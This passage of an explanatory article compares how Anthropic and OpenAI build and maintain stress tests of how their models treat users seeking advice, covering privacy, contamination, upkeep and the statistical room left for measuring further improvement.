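| Privacy | Staff checked some grades by hand, using conversations that users had shared | Software removed identifying details before the replays; the October documents don't describe how OpenAI prepared the hard cases |
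| Contamination | Training scenarios and test conversations have similar patterns | The same written guide shaped both training and measurement |
| Upkeep | Needs newly shared failures as models and users change | Part of the standard tests, but OpenAI warns that later results may not be comparable |

Anthropic's test may be harder to maintain. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for only a limited period, so it had to use feedback to study trends from late 2024 to late 2025. Feedback also changes over time, because as models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer to report and other problems make up a larger share. A stress test that Anthropic refreshes from feedback every year could therefore become harder or easier without any change in how Claude treats people who ask it for advice.

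OpenAI's hard test has less room to show further improvement. The updated GPT-5 failed on about 24 of roughly 1,000 conversations (2.4%). If a later model failed on only 12, the difference would barely exceed the margin of error. OpenAI says it designs these tests to keep models from scoring close to 100%, so it will have to keep adding harder cases and rerunning older models on them.
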